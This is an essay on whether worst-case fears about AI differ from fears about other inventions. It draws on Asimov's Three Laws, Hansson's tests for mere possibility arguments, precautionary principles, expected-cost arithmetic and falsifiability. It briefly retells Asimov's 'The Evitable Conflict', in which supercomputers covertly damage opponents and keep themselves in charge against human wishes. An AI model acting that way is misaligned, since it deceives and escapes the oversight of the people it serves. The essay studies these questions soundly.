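# Whether worst-case fears about AI differ from fears about other inventions

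## Asimov's argument that a robot is one more artifact

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that would otherwise require human thought. Some people who build and study these systems fear that AI could end in disaster for all of humanity. Such a danger is usually called an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others answer that people have told stories of disaster about many inventions, and that AI is one more invention. Isaac Asimov (1920–1992), a biochemist who became one of the best-known science-fiction writers of the twentieth century, took a side in this dispute before the technology existed, when computers still filled whole rooms. He held that a robot is an artifact like a knife or a staircase and that, like all artifacts, it is dangerous but can be given safeguards.

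In *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov (1964) recalls that the science fiction he read in the 1930s kept repeating one plot, in which somebody builds a robot and the robot destroys its maker. The plot went back to Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) and to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which gave English the word "robot" and in which the robots wipe out humankind. Asimov read both as retellings of the Faust legend, in which a man seeks forbidden knowledge and is punished for it, and he resented the moral. He granted that knowledge has its dangers but argued that people can use knowledge to guard against them, as they do when they put hilts on knives, banisters on stairs, insulation on electric wiring and safety valves on pressure cookers. "Consider a robot, then, as simply another artifact," he wrote. He argued that engineers will design robots for safety as they design other things,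 and that if a robot can imitate human thinking, they will design that thinking too and build safeguards into it.

Asimov conceded that the safety people achieve is sometimes insufficient, because of limits in nature or in the human mind, and that a robot's safety "may not be perfect (what is?)". His argument therefore supports expecting ordinary dangers and precautions with robots, but it doesn't guarantee that the precautions will work. How much that matters depends largely on how bad a failure can get. When the valve on a pressure cooker sticks, somebody gets burned and the manufacturer improves the valve. Imperfect safety is tolerable there because people survive the failure and learn from it. Someone worried about existential risk doubts that this would be true of AI.

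### The Three Laws and the Frankenstein complex

Asimov's safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first listed in a story in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the first two. *A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987) calls the laws engineering safeguards, and Asimov spoke of them that way himself. In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, he wanted a robot to meet safety standards "as any other machine should". He went further in a 1983 lecture, which NASA printed in Burke, Bergman and Asimov's *The Impact of Science on Society* (1985), and said that the laws "apply to all tools". A tool must be safe, or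 nobody will use it. It must do its job, provided it does so safely. If possible, it should also survive the job so that it can be used again.

The generalisation does not fully hold. Asimov's example in the lecture is a sword, whose hilt keeps the swordsman's fingers off the blade. The First Law protects every human being, including the swordsman's opponent, and no sword has ever met that standard. People also accept some tools that kill their users. In "The Myth of the Machine", an essay of January 1976 that he reprinted in *66 Essays on the Past Present Future* (1993), Asimov put the toll of the automobile at fifty thousand American deaths a year, and doubted that anyone seriously expected Americans to give it up. The history of tools supports a weaker claim than the Three Laws, which is that makers guard against the harms that buyers notice and mind, and the public tolerates much of the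 rest.

In the lecture in Burke and colleagues, Asimov also describes a safeguard that failed. A few years earlier, a robot in a Japanese factory had killed a young mechanic. By Asimov's account, a chain-link fence surrounded the machine, and opening the gate cut the power. The mechanic jumped the fence to save a second and a half, switched the robot off by hand, and apparently hit the "on" button with his elbow while he was working. His back was where a gear should have been, and the robot ground into it. Asimov explained that industrial robots were only computerised levers, too simple to carry the laws inside them, so the engineers had put the First Law into the fence. The newspapers reported that a robot had killed a human being, and he thought their readers pictured a monster cornering its victim.

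Asimov called the unreasoning fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers the Frankenstein complex. In his early stories it afflicts people who insist that harmless machines are deadly. When a member of the audience asked about limits on computers, he described it more broadly. The societies in his fiction keep robots off the Earth because people do not want to lose their jobs or go through a painful transition, and because they do not trust robots to be harmless. Of these reasons, only the distrust fits the label, and only if the safeguards are good. The worries about work are reasonable, and Asimov shared them up to a point. He expected jobs to disappear as industry took on robots, and he was not sure society was wise or humane enough to prevent needless suffering.

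Asimov's own stories show many ways in which a robot's safeguards could fail. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated the stories as thought experiments in design. In one, a robot has a weakly worded order to approach a source of danger and a strong drive to preserve itself, so it circles the danger endlessly at the distance where the two balance. In another, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear. In a third, officials shorten the First Law so that robots may not injure people but need not rescue them. Such a robot could drop a weight toward a man, knowing it was fast enough to catch the weight, and then be free to let it fall. In 1985 Asimov added a Zeroth Law, which ranks above the others and forbids a robot to harm humanity. One of his characters immediately objects that nobody can point to humanity or see when it has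 been harmed.

The most relevant of these plots is "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), which Deseret News retold in March 2026. Supercomputers called the Machines run the world economy under the Three Laws. They start to make small errors that damage members of a society that opposes them. A robot psychologist works out that the Machines are doing this because they have concluded that people will come to less harm if the Machines stay in charge, though nobody asked them to. The general problem is now called misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. It can happen without malice, as it does in the story.

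In remarks from October 1976, printed in *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov* (Ingersoll, 1987), Asimov warned against inferring his beliefs from stories about dangerous robots. He had written "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", in which the robots get round the laws and become a danger, because it made a dramatic story. Indignant readers accused him of going over to the other side, but he said he believed that people who could build robots would also know enough to build safeguards into them.

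That belief relied on the 1964 introduction's premise that human engineers would design a robot's thought processes. The premise does not hold for today's leading AI systems. Their developers do not write out the thinking step by step, but train very large networks on data and then test how the result behaves. They can still add safeguards, but they add many of them through more training and must then check whether it worked, so they have less assurance than an engineer who fits a banister.

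### Control, the bomb and the fear of replacement

"The Myth of the Machine" is the text hardest to reconcile with the view that Asimov thought fear of machines merely silly. It begins with the control people have over their tools. A chipped pebble hardly leaves the user's hand, while a thrown spear can't be controlled after its release, and Asimov saw the whole trend of technology as a continuing move toward less control. "As the human control decreases, the machine becomes frightening in exact proportion," he wrote. People can also foresee a machine that escapes control altogether, and fear it before it exists.

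Asimov's comparison can support either side. It puts AI on the same scale of fear as the pebble and the spear, as the claim that a robot is one more artifact requires. But it puts intelligent machines at the far end of that scale, where the case for worry is strongest if the fear reflects a real danger. Asimov was describing a feeling, and he did not say how well it matches the danger.

Asimov argued that for most of history people lived with the feeling easily enough. They met the evils of technology with more technology, such as a chimney for the smoke of the indoor fire, a shield against the spear, and a wall against the massed army. In 1976 he claimed that no culture had ever voluntarily given up an important technology because of its harms. He took this back in an afterword after learning that Japan had adopted and then abandoned firearms, though he thought Japan was a special case because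 it was isolated and had a warrior class to protect.

The fission bomb of 1945, Asimov wrote, was the first advance whose possible evil many people thought no conceivable good could outweigh, and the first that so large a share of the population wanted to abandon. People then came to oppose other technologies, including biological weapons, breeder reactors, certain genetic experiments on microorganisms and even spray cans. He argued that people tolerate a machine that harms a few because most of them escape the harm and enjoy the benefit. Their fear of a machine overwhelms their love of it only when it threatens everybody, so that each person begins to feel that he will not escape.

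Asimov thought that every advance provokes a mild fear, but the fear that an invention will physically destroy the human race was only about thirty years old in 1976. This makes it hard to cite him in support of the view that all such fears are alike.

Asimov thought the fear of being replaced was even deeper and far older. He found it in *Frankenstein* and in the Greek myths, where Kronos overthrows his father and then falls to his own son, Zeus. Bombs could only destroy people, he wrote, whereas "the computer might supplant us". In 1976 he answered this fear by arguing that Zeus was the better ruler, and that intelligent machines might likewise replace us, and "rightly so". Later that year he told the interviewers in Ingersoll much the same. *Homo sapiens* had no divine right to the top position, he said, and was looking after the Earth so badly that other forms of life would be better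 off with a successor. Asimov was therefore calm about intelligent machines partly because he did not mind humanity being replaced, and that part of his argument cannot reassure anyone who does. He later said that he had come to a subtler view by September 1983.

Asimov's lecture of that year is gentler. He now expected computers to become as intelligent as people, but never in the same way. He thought insight, imagination and creativity were work for human beings "and only human beings", while arithmetic and filing were trivial jobs that had been wasting good brains. He compared the two kinds of intelligence to wheels and legs: wheels are faster on a road, but nobody takes a car from the bedroom to the bathroom. He added that it might not pay to build a machine that could write stories when there were already plenty of unemployed writers. AI has largely overtaken his expectation that creative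 work would remain human. By late 2026 it writes stories and computer programs on request and has proved theorems that mathematicians had sought to prove for decades.

When asked in the same session whether he still thought humanity was heading for disaster, Asimov said that someone could press the button tomorrow. Besides nuclear war, he listed growing population, pollution, the misuse of resources and acid rain, and he thought civilisation could be destroyed from at least a dozen directions. He took worst cases seriously but did not count the computer among them.

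### Three claims and one reply

Later critics of AI fears make the same comparison with other inventions, but they base it on three claims that are easy to confuse and need different evidence.

One claim is that worst-case fears prove too much because they can be raised about any invention. If the bare possibility of disaster were a good reason to stop AI, it would also have been a good reason to stop the catapult, which a Spartan king in one of Asimov's anecdotes complained would put an end to human valour. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls reasoning that rests only on what an action can lead to a mere possibility argument. Asimov comes close to the claim's premise when he writes that any technological advance can do both good and harm, and that people respond to it with both love and fear, but he concludes that people should build safeguards. Even when the claim succeeds, it only answers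 fears based on possibility alone, and a fear supported by an account of how the harm would happen and how likely it is needs a separate answer.

Another claim, made by the investor Marc Andreessen and the start-up Mechanize, is that predictions of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against them. Asimov did not make this claim in the 1964 introduction, "The Myth of the Machine" or the 1983 lecture. He came closest to the subject when he argued for the opposite side, while writing against the "Star Wars" missile defence of the 1980s. He discussed nuclear winter, the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block the sunlight and starve most living things. Conservatives tended to say that the theory rested on unlikely assumptions. Asimov asked how anybody could test it without fighting the war to see whether it killed the whole human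 race or only half.

He did not think the lack of a safe test was a reason to dismiss the danger. He also had indirect evidence. A volcano in the East Indies had erupted in 1815, and New England had snow in every month of the following year. Studies of dust storms on Mars had added to what scientists knew about dust and climate. Researchers could study some of the steps that would lead to the final disaster without testing the disaster itself. It is fair to ask anyone who predicts an AI catastrophe whether some of the steps leading to it can be studied too.

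The remaining historical claim is that fears of this sort have usually been wrong. Asimov argued this way about work in Burke and colleagues, where he told his audience that advances in technology create more jobs than they destroy. The answer such an argument gives can depend on its reference class, the set of past cases compared with the new one. Labour-saving machines are a very different class from weapons that could kill everybody. The historical claim is also hard to reconcile with the charge that these fears are unfalsifiable, because if earlier predictions of disaster turned out wrong, something did count against them. A critic who makes both claims has to explain why the old fears could be proved wrong and the new ones cannot, perhaps because the old ones came with dates or definite effects that people could look for.

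The opposing argument is that AI has features earlier inventions lacked, chiefly that it may copy itself, improve itself and act on its own. AI agents already act on their own. A user gives an agent a goal, and the agent itself chooses and carries out the steps toward it, for instance by searching the web or by writing and running programs.

If the reply is right, it weakens the historical claim most, because the history of knives and looms would then be little guide to AI. It also responds to the charge of proving too much by giving a reason for fear that does not apply to every invention. It is a weaker response to the charge of unfalsifiability, although researchers can at least test whether a given system has the features. Every invention is new in some respect, so the reply has to show that what is new about AI affects the danger, which in Asimov's terms means affecting whether the safeguards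 hold. A hilt works because the knife stays as the cutler made it and lies still until somebody picks it up. Asimov saw some of the difficulty himself. Clarke reports that he pointed out that making sure robots comply with their laws would become harder once other robots were designing and building them.

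## When the mere possibility of disaster is a reason to act

Worst-case reasoning means arguing for or against an action based on its worst possible outcome, whether or not anyone can estimate how probable that outcome is. The objection that this reasoning proves too much, because people can tell a story of disaster about any invention, only works against stories with no support. It is harder to say what support a story needs before it should change a decision, and people who have worked on this question disagree, mostly about whether anyone can answer it without probabilities.

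### Mere possibility arguments

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, considers this question for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Critics warned of implants that would control people's minds and enthusiasts promised devices that would clear blocked arteries, but nobody knew whether either would ever work. Risk analysts had little to contribute, because they estimate the probabilities of well-defined events such as an accidental explosion. Decision theorists speak of risk when people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and of uncertainty when they do not. The debate about nanotechnology went beyond this kind of uncertainty, because people did not even know what the options and outcomes would be.

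People in that position fall back on mere possibility arguments, which have two forms:

- Negative: A can lead to B. B would be bad. Therefore nobody should do A.
- Positive: A can lead to B. B would be good. Therefore somebody should do A.

In both "AI can wipe out humanity, so stop" and "AI can cure cancer, so hurry", the reason to act is a mere possibility, of harm in the first and of benefit in the second. Any objection to this form of argument applies to both.

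Sometimes the mere possibility of disaster is reason enough to act. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him not to, because it could be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but he should still put it down. Compare an argument against research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, on the ground that they might prove toxic after many years of use. They might, but they might also lead to a better treatment than any doctor now has, and the warning doesn't count for much until somebody weighs the two possibilities. The visitor has almost nothing to weigh against the danger, because pulling the trigger would give him only a moment's amusement and putting the pistol down does not endanger him.

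The main trouble with mere possibility arguments is that there is no end to them. Causes branch so unpredictably that almost any action can lead to something terrible or something wonderful. For example, almost anything a government does could start a social conflict that grows into a war, and so could whatever it might do instead. Hansson therefore leaves the possibility of war out of the decision unless there is some reason to find it more credible for one option than for another. People go wrong when they reason only from the possibilities that somebody happens to have mentioned, or pick the ones that suit what they already think. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Hansson adds that the danger of a one-sided selection is greatest when well-funded or passionate groups have mobilised on only one side.

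### The tests of alternative effects and alternative causes

Hansson proposed two tests for identifying the arguments that matter. In the test of alternative effects, one keeps the action A fixed and looks for an opposite effect, B′. An argument against A because it could lead to a bad outcome B fails if A could also lead to a good outcome B′, B′ is no less plausible than B, and bringing about B′ is at least as urgent as avoiding B. B′ counts as "no less plausible" even when nobody can tell which outcome is more plausible, so a person who cannot rank the two cannot rely on either. If B and B′ are equally urgent, they cancel out, and the test gives no reason to go ahead with A.

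One of Hansson's examples is insect-sized flying robots, which critics feared would be used as weapons. The same robots could gather intelligence, and if states are less likely to fight when each knows what the other is doing, the robots could prevent wars. A critic may answer that terrorists could use them too, and a defender may reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't say which side is right. The test is useful here because it makes both sides state their assumptions.

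Under the test of alternative causes, the chance that action A will lead to a bad outcome B is no reason to avoid A if B, or something just as bad, is at least as plausible without A. Some people opposed nanotechnology because it could widen the gap between those who have the latest technology and those who lack it. But any useful new technology could do that, including whichever ones would get the money if nanotechnology did not. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Supporters said that nanotechnology could make it cheap to desalinate seawater, but they had no outline of how it would do so, and biotechnology might achieve this first.

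This second test makes precise the complaint that an argument proves too much. The test is to replace AI with another technology in the sentence and see whether the sentence becomes less believable. An argument fails if the sentence stays just as believable, and the complaint holds only against arguments that fail.

In 2011 Hansson built both tests into a five-step procedure. The first step is a deliberate search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions. Scientists then examine these arguments, and may refute some or make them more specific. The two tests are the third step. The fourth is to judge how serious the surviving arguments are. An argument is more serious if the technology is new, if its effects have no limit in space or time, or if it interferes with complex systems. These features matter because people have no record to consult for something new, cannot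 count on distance or time to contain an unlimited harm, and are bad at predicting what follows when something disturbs an ecosystem or a climate. In the last step, hypothetical retrospection, decision-makers look for a course of action that they could still defend when they look back.

The scientific step can rule out some feared disasters. Hansson recalls the scare of 1969 over polywater, a supposed form of water that people feared would turn all other water on Earth into polywater and end life. Some people called for precautions, but researchers soon showed that the substance did not exist. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court over the tiny chance that it would destroy the planet. Physicists pointed out that such collisions were not new, since particles of the same or higher energy strike the Earth from space all the time.

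Science does not have to reach certainty either. Researchers have found no difference in autism rates between people who received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and people who didn't, and nobody has come up with a plausible way the vaccine could cause autism. Nobody can prove that it never contributes to autism in any child, but that is possible only in the sense that strawberry ice cream might cause autism, or that the vaccine might protect against it.

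### The catastrophe principle and Pascal's Wager

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective measures against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version has the same three parts, which *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains. A damage condition specifies the kind of harm, a knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the link between an activity and that harm, and a remedy specifies the response, which can be anything from more research to a ban. In a well-known version from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, the damage condition covers any harm to human health or the environment. A threat can meet the knowledge condition even if scientists have not fully established its causes and effects. The remedy is "precautionary measures",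 but this version doesn't specify which ones or who pays for them.

Manson's objection concerns the version that combines the greatest damage with the least knowledge, which he named the catastrophe principle. Under this principle, if an activity could, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe, we should apply the remedy. He thought it fails for the same reason as Pascal's Wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people should believe in the Christian God because unbelief might bring them eternal suffering. The usual reply is that there may be another god who rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe as insurance. Likewise, a remedy may also lead to catastrophe. For example, a ban on some technology could stop people from developing the medicine that would have ended a future plague.

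| | The technology is the danger | The ban is the danger | Neither is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the technology | Catastrophe | Benefits of the technology | Benefits of the technology |
| Ban the technology | Cost of the ban | Catastrophe | Cost of the ban |

If people know only that each column is possible, either row could end in catastrophe, and a rule against every option that can lead to catastrophe forbids both. The ban looks obviously wise to someone who has thought of only the first and last columns. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, finds the same pattern in real policy. Research on new viruses might help to stop a pandemic or cause one, and missile defence might make nuclear war less deadly or set it off. To choose between the rows, people need some reason to think one column more credible than the other. Manson's objection does not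 show that they never have such a reason.

Critics sometimes dismiss all worry about AI as a Pascal's Wager. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the comparison only fits minute probabilities. People who work on AI safety had given the post's author figures such as 10% or 50% for human extinction within ten years. The author was more sceptical and, if forced to name a number, would say perhaps 1%, but people reason about chances of that size all the time. This is a good reply if there are good reasons for the numbers, but saying "1%" does not by itself show that extinction is more than a bare possibility.

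A commenter on the post thought the critics were referring to the chance that an enormous future population will ever exist. Some advocates want to prevent extinction mainly for the sake of that population, and the chance of its existing may be tiny even if the chance of extinction is not.

### The arithmetic of a very large loss

Suppose a precaution costs C and the disaster it guards against would cost L. The precaution lowers the probability of the disaster from p to q. On average it saves (p − q) × L, so it pays when

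(p − q) × L > C, which is the same as p − q > C/L.

The precaution in this example costs $1 billion. Phillips-Robins quotes a minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction, by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. Someone who also counts the people who would have lived in later centuries might choose a far higher figure, as in the last row.

| Loss from the disaster (L) | Reduction in probability above which $1 billion pays (C/L) |
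|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 10 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
| $600 trillion | 1 in 600,000 |
| $1 million trillion | 1 in 1 billion |

The second column gives the probability that the precaution removes, which may be much smaller than the probability of the disaster. If the precaution removes only a tenth of the danger and the loss would be $600 trillion, the money is well spent only if the probability of the disaster is above 1 in 60,000. Even a 10% danger justifies no spending if spending cannot reduce it.

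As the loss L grows, the ratio of the precaution's cost to the loss, C/L, falls toward zero. Some loss is therefore large enough to justify the cost of any reduction in probability, however small, and anyone who wants a precaution can justify it by describing a bigger disaster. Posner gives the example of a suggestion that a particle accelerator might create a "strangelet", a clump of matter that would collapse the Earth into a very dense ball. If extinction is bad enough, the suggestion alone would justify banning accelerators.

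The same arithmetic shows why Manson's objection is so damaging. If the remedy adds a probability r of a rival catastrophe of the same size, the condition for acting becomes p − q − r > C/L. When L is enormous, C/L is close to zero, and the decision depends on whether p − q is larger than r. Knowing that both are above zero does not help. People need evidence about which is larger, and they need it most when the stakes are highest, because ordinary costs then barely affect the decision.

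Phillips-Robins gives a reason to hesitate over the easy fix of ignoring every probability below some cut-off. A policy with a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is clearly better than one that is certain to save a single life. Lowering the chance a little and multiplying the lives again seems to give a better policy still. After enough repetitions, the chance of success is arbitrarily close to zero, though every step looked like an improvement. A cut-off rejects one of those steps, and it is hard to say why it should be that one. Phillips-Robins would instead give claims less credibility as their stakes rise, because a claim that a policy will save ten lives may well be true, while a claim that it will save billions suggests that somebody has made a mistake. Officials who rely on a tiny probability of a huge loss should also be able to make a convincing case without the numbers.

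The philosopher Huw Price also relates stakes to probability, but he worries much more about dismissing a danger too soon. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could cause the seals in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets to fail. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. For AI, Price suggests a comparison with airlines, which have perhaps one serious accident in ten million flights. He calls this rate a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from a technology that could threaten the species. Because wrongly dismissing the danger would do so much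 harm, he puts the heavier burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it.

Price's rule is sound as a rule about what to investigate, because looking into a danger takes few resources. But applying it requires a reason to put the probability above the bar, however low the bar is. The *Challenger* engineers had one, since they had designed the seals and could explain how the cold would make them fail. Price concedes that the link is less direct with AI, and he relies on the fact that many leading scientists in the field are concerned. Their concern is evidence, though its weight depends on their reasons for it. The same low bar applies to the remedy, so if a ban could cause an equally large catastrophe, nobody should ignore that possibility either.

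An example without numbers shows how the stakes affect the standard of proof. In Hansson (2004), *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, a man opens a revolver, checks it carefully and says he knows that it is empty. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no and start talking about probabilities, even though his evidence hasn't changed. Scientists, too, ask for strong proof before they accept a claim into the general body of knowledge, but a government that waited for such proof before acting on early signs that a chemical is toxic would be hard to defend. Hansson wants a more direct route from data to policy for these cases, though he insists that scientists must still judge the data.

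### Acting without probabilities

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people sometimes have no basis for assigning probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty, they can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is. One rule for such cases is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Maximin doesn't help if every imaginable outcome counts, because allowing a technology and banning it have the same worst outcome in the table above.

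The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought the rule reasonable only in the unusual case where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for any gain beyond the minimum that maximin secures, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the other options. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into what he called a core precautionary principle. He asks readers to choose between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If they have no idea of the probabilities, B is the sensible choice. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that only credible threats count. The pistol in the arms factory arguably meets all these conditions, and the threat is credible because everyone knows what pistols do.

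*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions even in the environmental cases he had in mind, and instead offers a handful of precautionary practices from navigation. The word "realistic" causes more trouble, because of a difficulty that Turner and Hartzell describe for any such condition. If the slightest indication of harm is enough, every activity qualifies, but if people must have solid evidence first, they cannot use the principle when the science is uncertain, which is the situation it was meant for.

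Phillips-Robins argues that setting a sensible threshold for action requires numbers, since an acceptable chance of an accident at a nuclear plant may be an unacceptable chance of a leak from a virus laboratory. Anyone who has those numbers might as well do an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. On this view, the concept of Knightian uncertainty, in which probabilities are unknown, is no use to officials anyway, because they have to choose and any choice, including doing nothing, is a bet.

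This argument goes too far, because ranking two possibilities takes less knowledge than estimating their probabilities. A person can have good reason to find one story more credible than its rival without being able to say that their probabilities are 3% and 1%. Hansson's tests require only the ranking, and it would be reasonable to call an outcome realistic when the argument for it passes them. Numbers become hard to avoid later, when people must decide how much to spend.

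The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, writing in 2024, defends Knightian uncertainty on different grounds. He argues that a person's choices may imply a probability without that probability having any basis, and notes that his two dogs also make choices about cars and strangers. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. But he thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, because people can often at least give a range for a probability, such as 1% to 5%.

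Sunstein objects that the conditions taken from Rawls make maximin trivial, since people should obviously avoid a catastrophe if they can do so without giving up much. Real precautions are expensive, and eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by guarding against it. Suppose one option could turn out anywhere from −5 to 10 and another anywhere from −6 to 15. Maximin selects the first. That is a poor choice if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters, but a much better one if the difference is life or death. A society that applied maximin to every catastrophe of unknown probability could spend all its money on the first few and have nothing left for lesser disasters that were 90% likely. Sunstein thinks no simple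 rule can settle the hardest cases, but he finds strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases the case for precaution on aversion to risk rather than aversion to unknown probabilities. Such an argument can support giving worst cases more attention than other outcomes without ignoring the others.

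In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) applies maximin directly to AI, in response to critics who held that governments should not act on AI risks that nobody can quantify. He points out that governments have acted on rough estimates before, including on climate change and pandemics, and he argues that maximin favours regulation when it reduces a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. Showing that a risk is nontrivial requires evidence, which he tries to provide by asking how likely researchers are to build AI that is more capable than people, how likely such a system would be to be misaligned, and what has happened to other species when a more capable one arrived. Some past cases bear on each question. Multiplying three rough guesses gives a very rough guess, but people can at least examine and argue about each one.

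### Why a simple cut-off is hard to defend

Most defenders of precaution want to allow a large enough ordinary benefit to make up for a slightly higher chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, uses AI research as an example, because most people welcome it for the sake of safer roads and better diagnoses even when they know about the warnings. He proved that such trade-offs are hard to combine with a precautionary rule.

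His first result concerns the rule that, when two policies could lead to equally bad catastrophes, people should prefer the one that makes catastrophe less likely, as long as the difference is big enough. The proof needs only rankings of likelihood, but numbers make it easier to follow. In an example where a difference counts once it reaches 1 in 1,000, the first policy is cautious. The second adds 1 in 5,000 to the chance of catastrophe but brings enough prosperity to be at least as good overall. The third makes the same change to the second, and so on for ten steps. Each policy is at least as good as the one before it, so the last should be at least as good as the first. But the chance of catastrophe has now risen by 1 in 500, which is big enough to count, so under the rule the first policy is better than the last, and the preferences are circular.

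The second result is that a rule with a fixed ceiling on risk can allow two choices separately but forbid them together. Suppose the ceiling is 1 in 1,000, and a regulator is considering two farm chemicals. Each has a 0.6 in 1,000 chance of causing an environmental catastrophe, and benefits that make up for it. She approves each on its own. Together they carry a risk of about 1.2 in 1,000, so the rule forbids the pair, even if the chemicals do not interact. To be sure of avoiding such conflicts, she would have to judge together all the chemicals that anyone will ever propose. A regulator who cleared AI systems one by one under such a ceiling would have the same problem.

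Stefánsson limits his results to precaution as a rule for choosing between policies when people can at least compare some likelihoods. They don't apply to complete ignorance or to precaution as advice on what to believe. A defender of precaution can also avoid them by refusing all trade-offs, but Stefánsson finds that too implausible to take seriously. The results still make it hard to believe that a single number could separate the disasters worth guarding against from the rest.

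### The claim that AI can lead to human extinction

Hansson's test of alternative effects compares the possibility that developing AI causes human extinction with the possibility that it prevents extinction, for instance by helping to design a vaccine against an engineered plague. Without further evidence, the second possibility is no less plausible than the first, and preventing extinction is as urgent as not causing it. The two possibilities therefore cancel, leaving no reason to stop or continue. Smaller benefits, such as safer roads, are less urgent than the survival of the species, so an optimist who wants to use this test has to identify a benefit as large as preventing extinction.

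The claim also fails the test of alternative causes, because humanity can die out without AI, through a nuclear war or a pandemic. As a bare statement of what can happen, the claim is equally true of the bicycle, which can lead to human extinction if a quarrel over the bicycle trade grows into a nuclear war. Critics who say that the same reasoning would justify fear of any invention are right about the claim in this form.

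An argument that could pass would need to look more like this:

1. Building AI systems of a certain kind can lead to human extinction through particular steps, and there is some evidence for each step.
2. Those steps are more plausible than the steps by which the same systems would prevent extinction.
3. Extinction is less plausible if nobody builds such systems.
4. A particular precaution makes the harmful steps less likely, by more than it adds to other dangers of the same size and by enough to justify its cost.
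5. Therefore, people should take that precaution.

The first premise is meant to establish more than mere possibility. In a short dialogue by Hansson, a smoker hears that cigarettes can kill him and replies that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk. His friend answers that about half of all smokers die early because they smoke, and that the dangers in food are far less certain. There is no comparable record of extinctions caused by AI, so the evidence will have to concern the separate steps. It also matters which systems the argument is about, since "AI" covers both a program that reads X-rays and an agent that works for days on its own.

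A narrower description also helps with the second premise. If a specialised medical program could design the vaccine, people could have it without building the dangerous kind of system, and the rival possibility would give them much less reason to build one. If only the most capable systems could design it, the same systems would bring both the rescue and the danger, and somebody would have to compare the two.

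AI's supposed differences from other inventions are relevant to the third premise. If AI can copy itself, improve itself and act on its own, those abilities matter to the extent that they open a route to extinction that the bicycle lacks, or make an existing route easier. Novelty alone is not enough, although it is one of Hansson's marks of seriousness. Self-copying would bear on another mark, because a harm that spreads by itself may have no obvious limit in space or time.

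People tend to skip the fourth premise. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between giving up an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size and repairing the damage afterwards, and these precautions need different amounts of support. A worldwide ban on AI would give up all its ordinary benefits and any rescue it might bring, so the case for a ban has to be strong on every premise. Safety testing before release sacrifices far less, and it is harder to think of a credible way it would end in catastrophe, so weaker evidence can justify it. But Turner and Hartzell point out that, for precautions in general, it is hard to know which measure will work best without some understanding of how the harm would come about. A safety test that looks for the wrong danger, for example, costs money without making disaster less likely.

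## Whether predictions of AI catastrophe can be tested

Evidence about the steps toward an AI catastrophe supports the prediction of one only if different evidence could have counted against it. The critics who call the prediction unfalsifiable take the idea of falsifiability from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), who held that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it.

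### Claims that people can confirm and claims they can refute

*Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2025) gives Popper's account of a scientific test. Researchers deduce predictions from a theory and pick out those that the currently accepted theory does not imply, especially any that the accepted theory contradicts. Then they compare these predictions with experiments. The theory passes for the time being if the predictions hold, and fails if any of them is wrong.

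Some statements can't fail in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the examples "unicorns exist" and "all swans are white". Finding one unicorn would prove the first statement, but no search can disprove it, because a unicorn that isn't in one forest may be in another. A single black swan refutes the second statement, though no number of white swans can prove it.

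The claim that AI could destroy humanity is like the claim that unicorns exist, because the lack of an example so far doesn't refute it. The claim that AI will stay safe is like the claim that all swans are white, since one counterexample would refute it. This difference depends on the claims having no time limit. If a prediction of catastrophe has a date, anyone can refute it by waiting, as easily as they can refute the claim that there is a unicorn in this paddock today.

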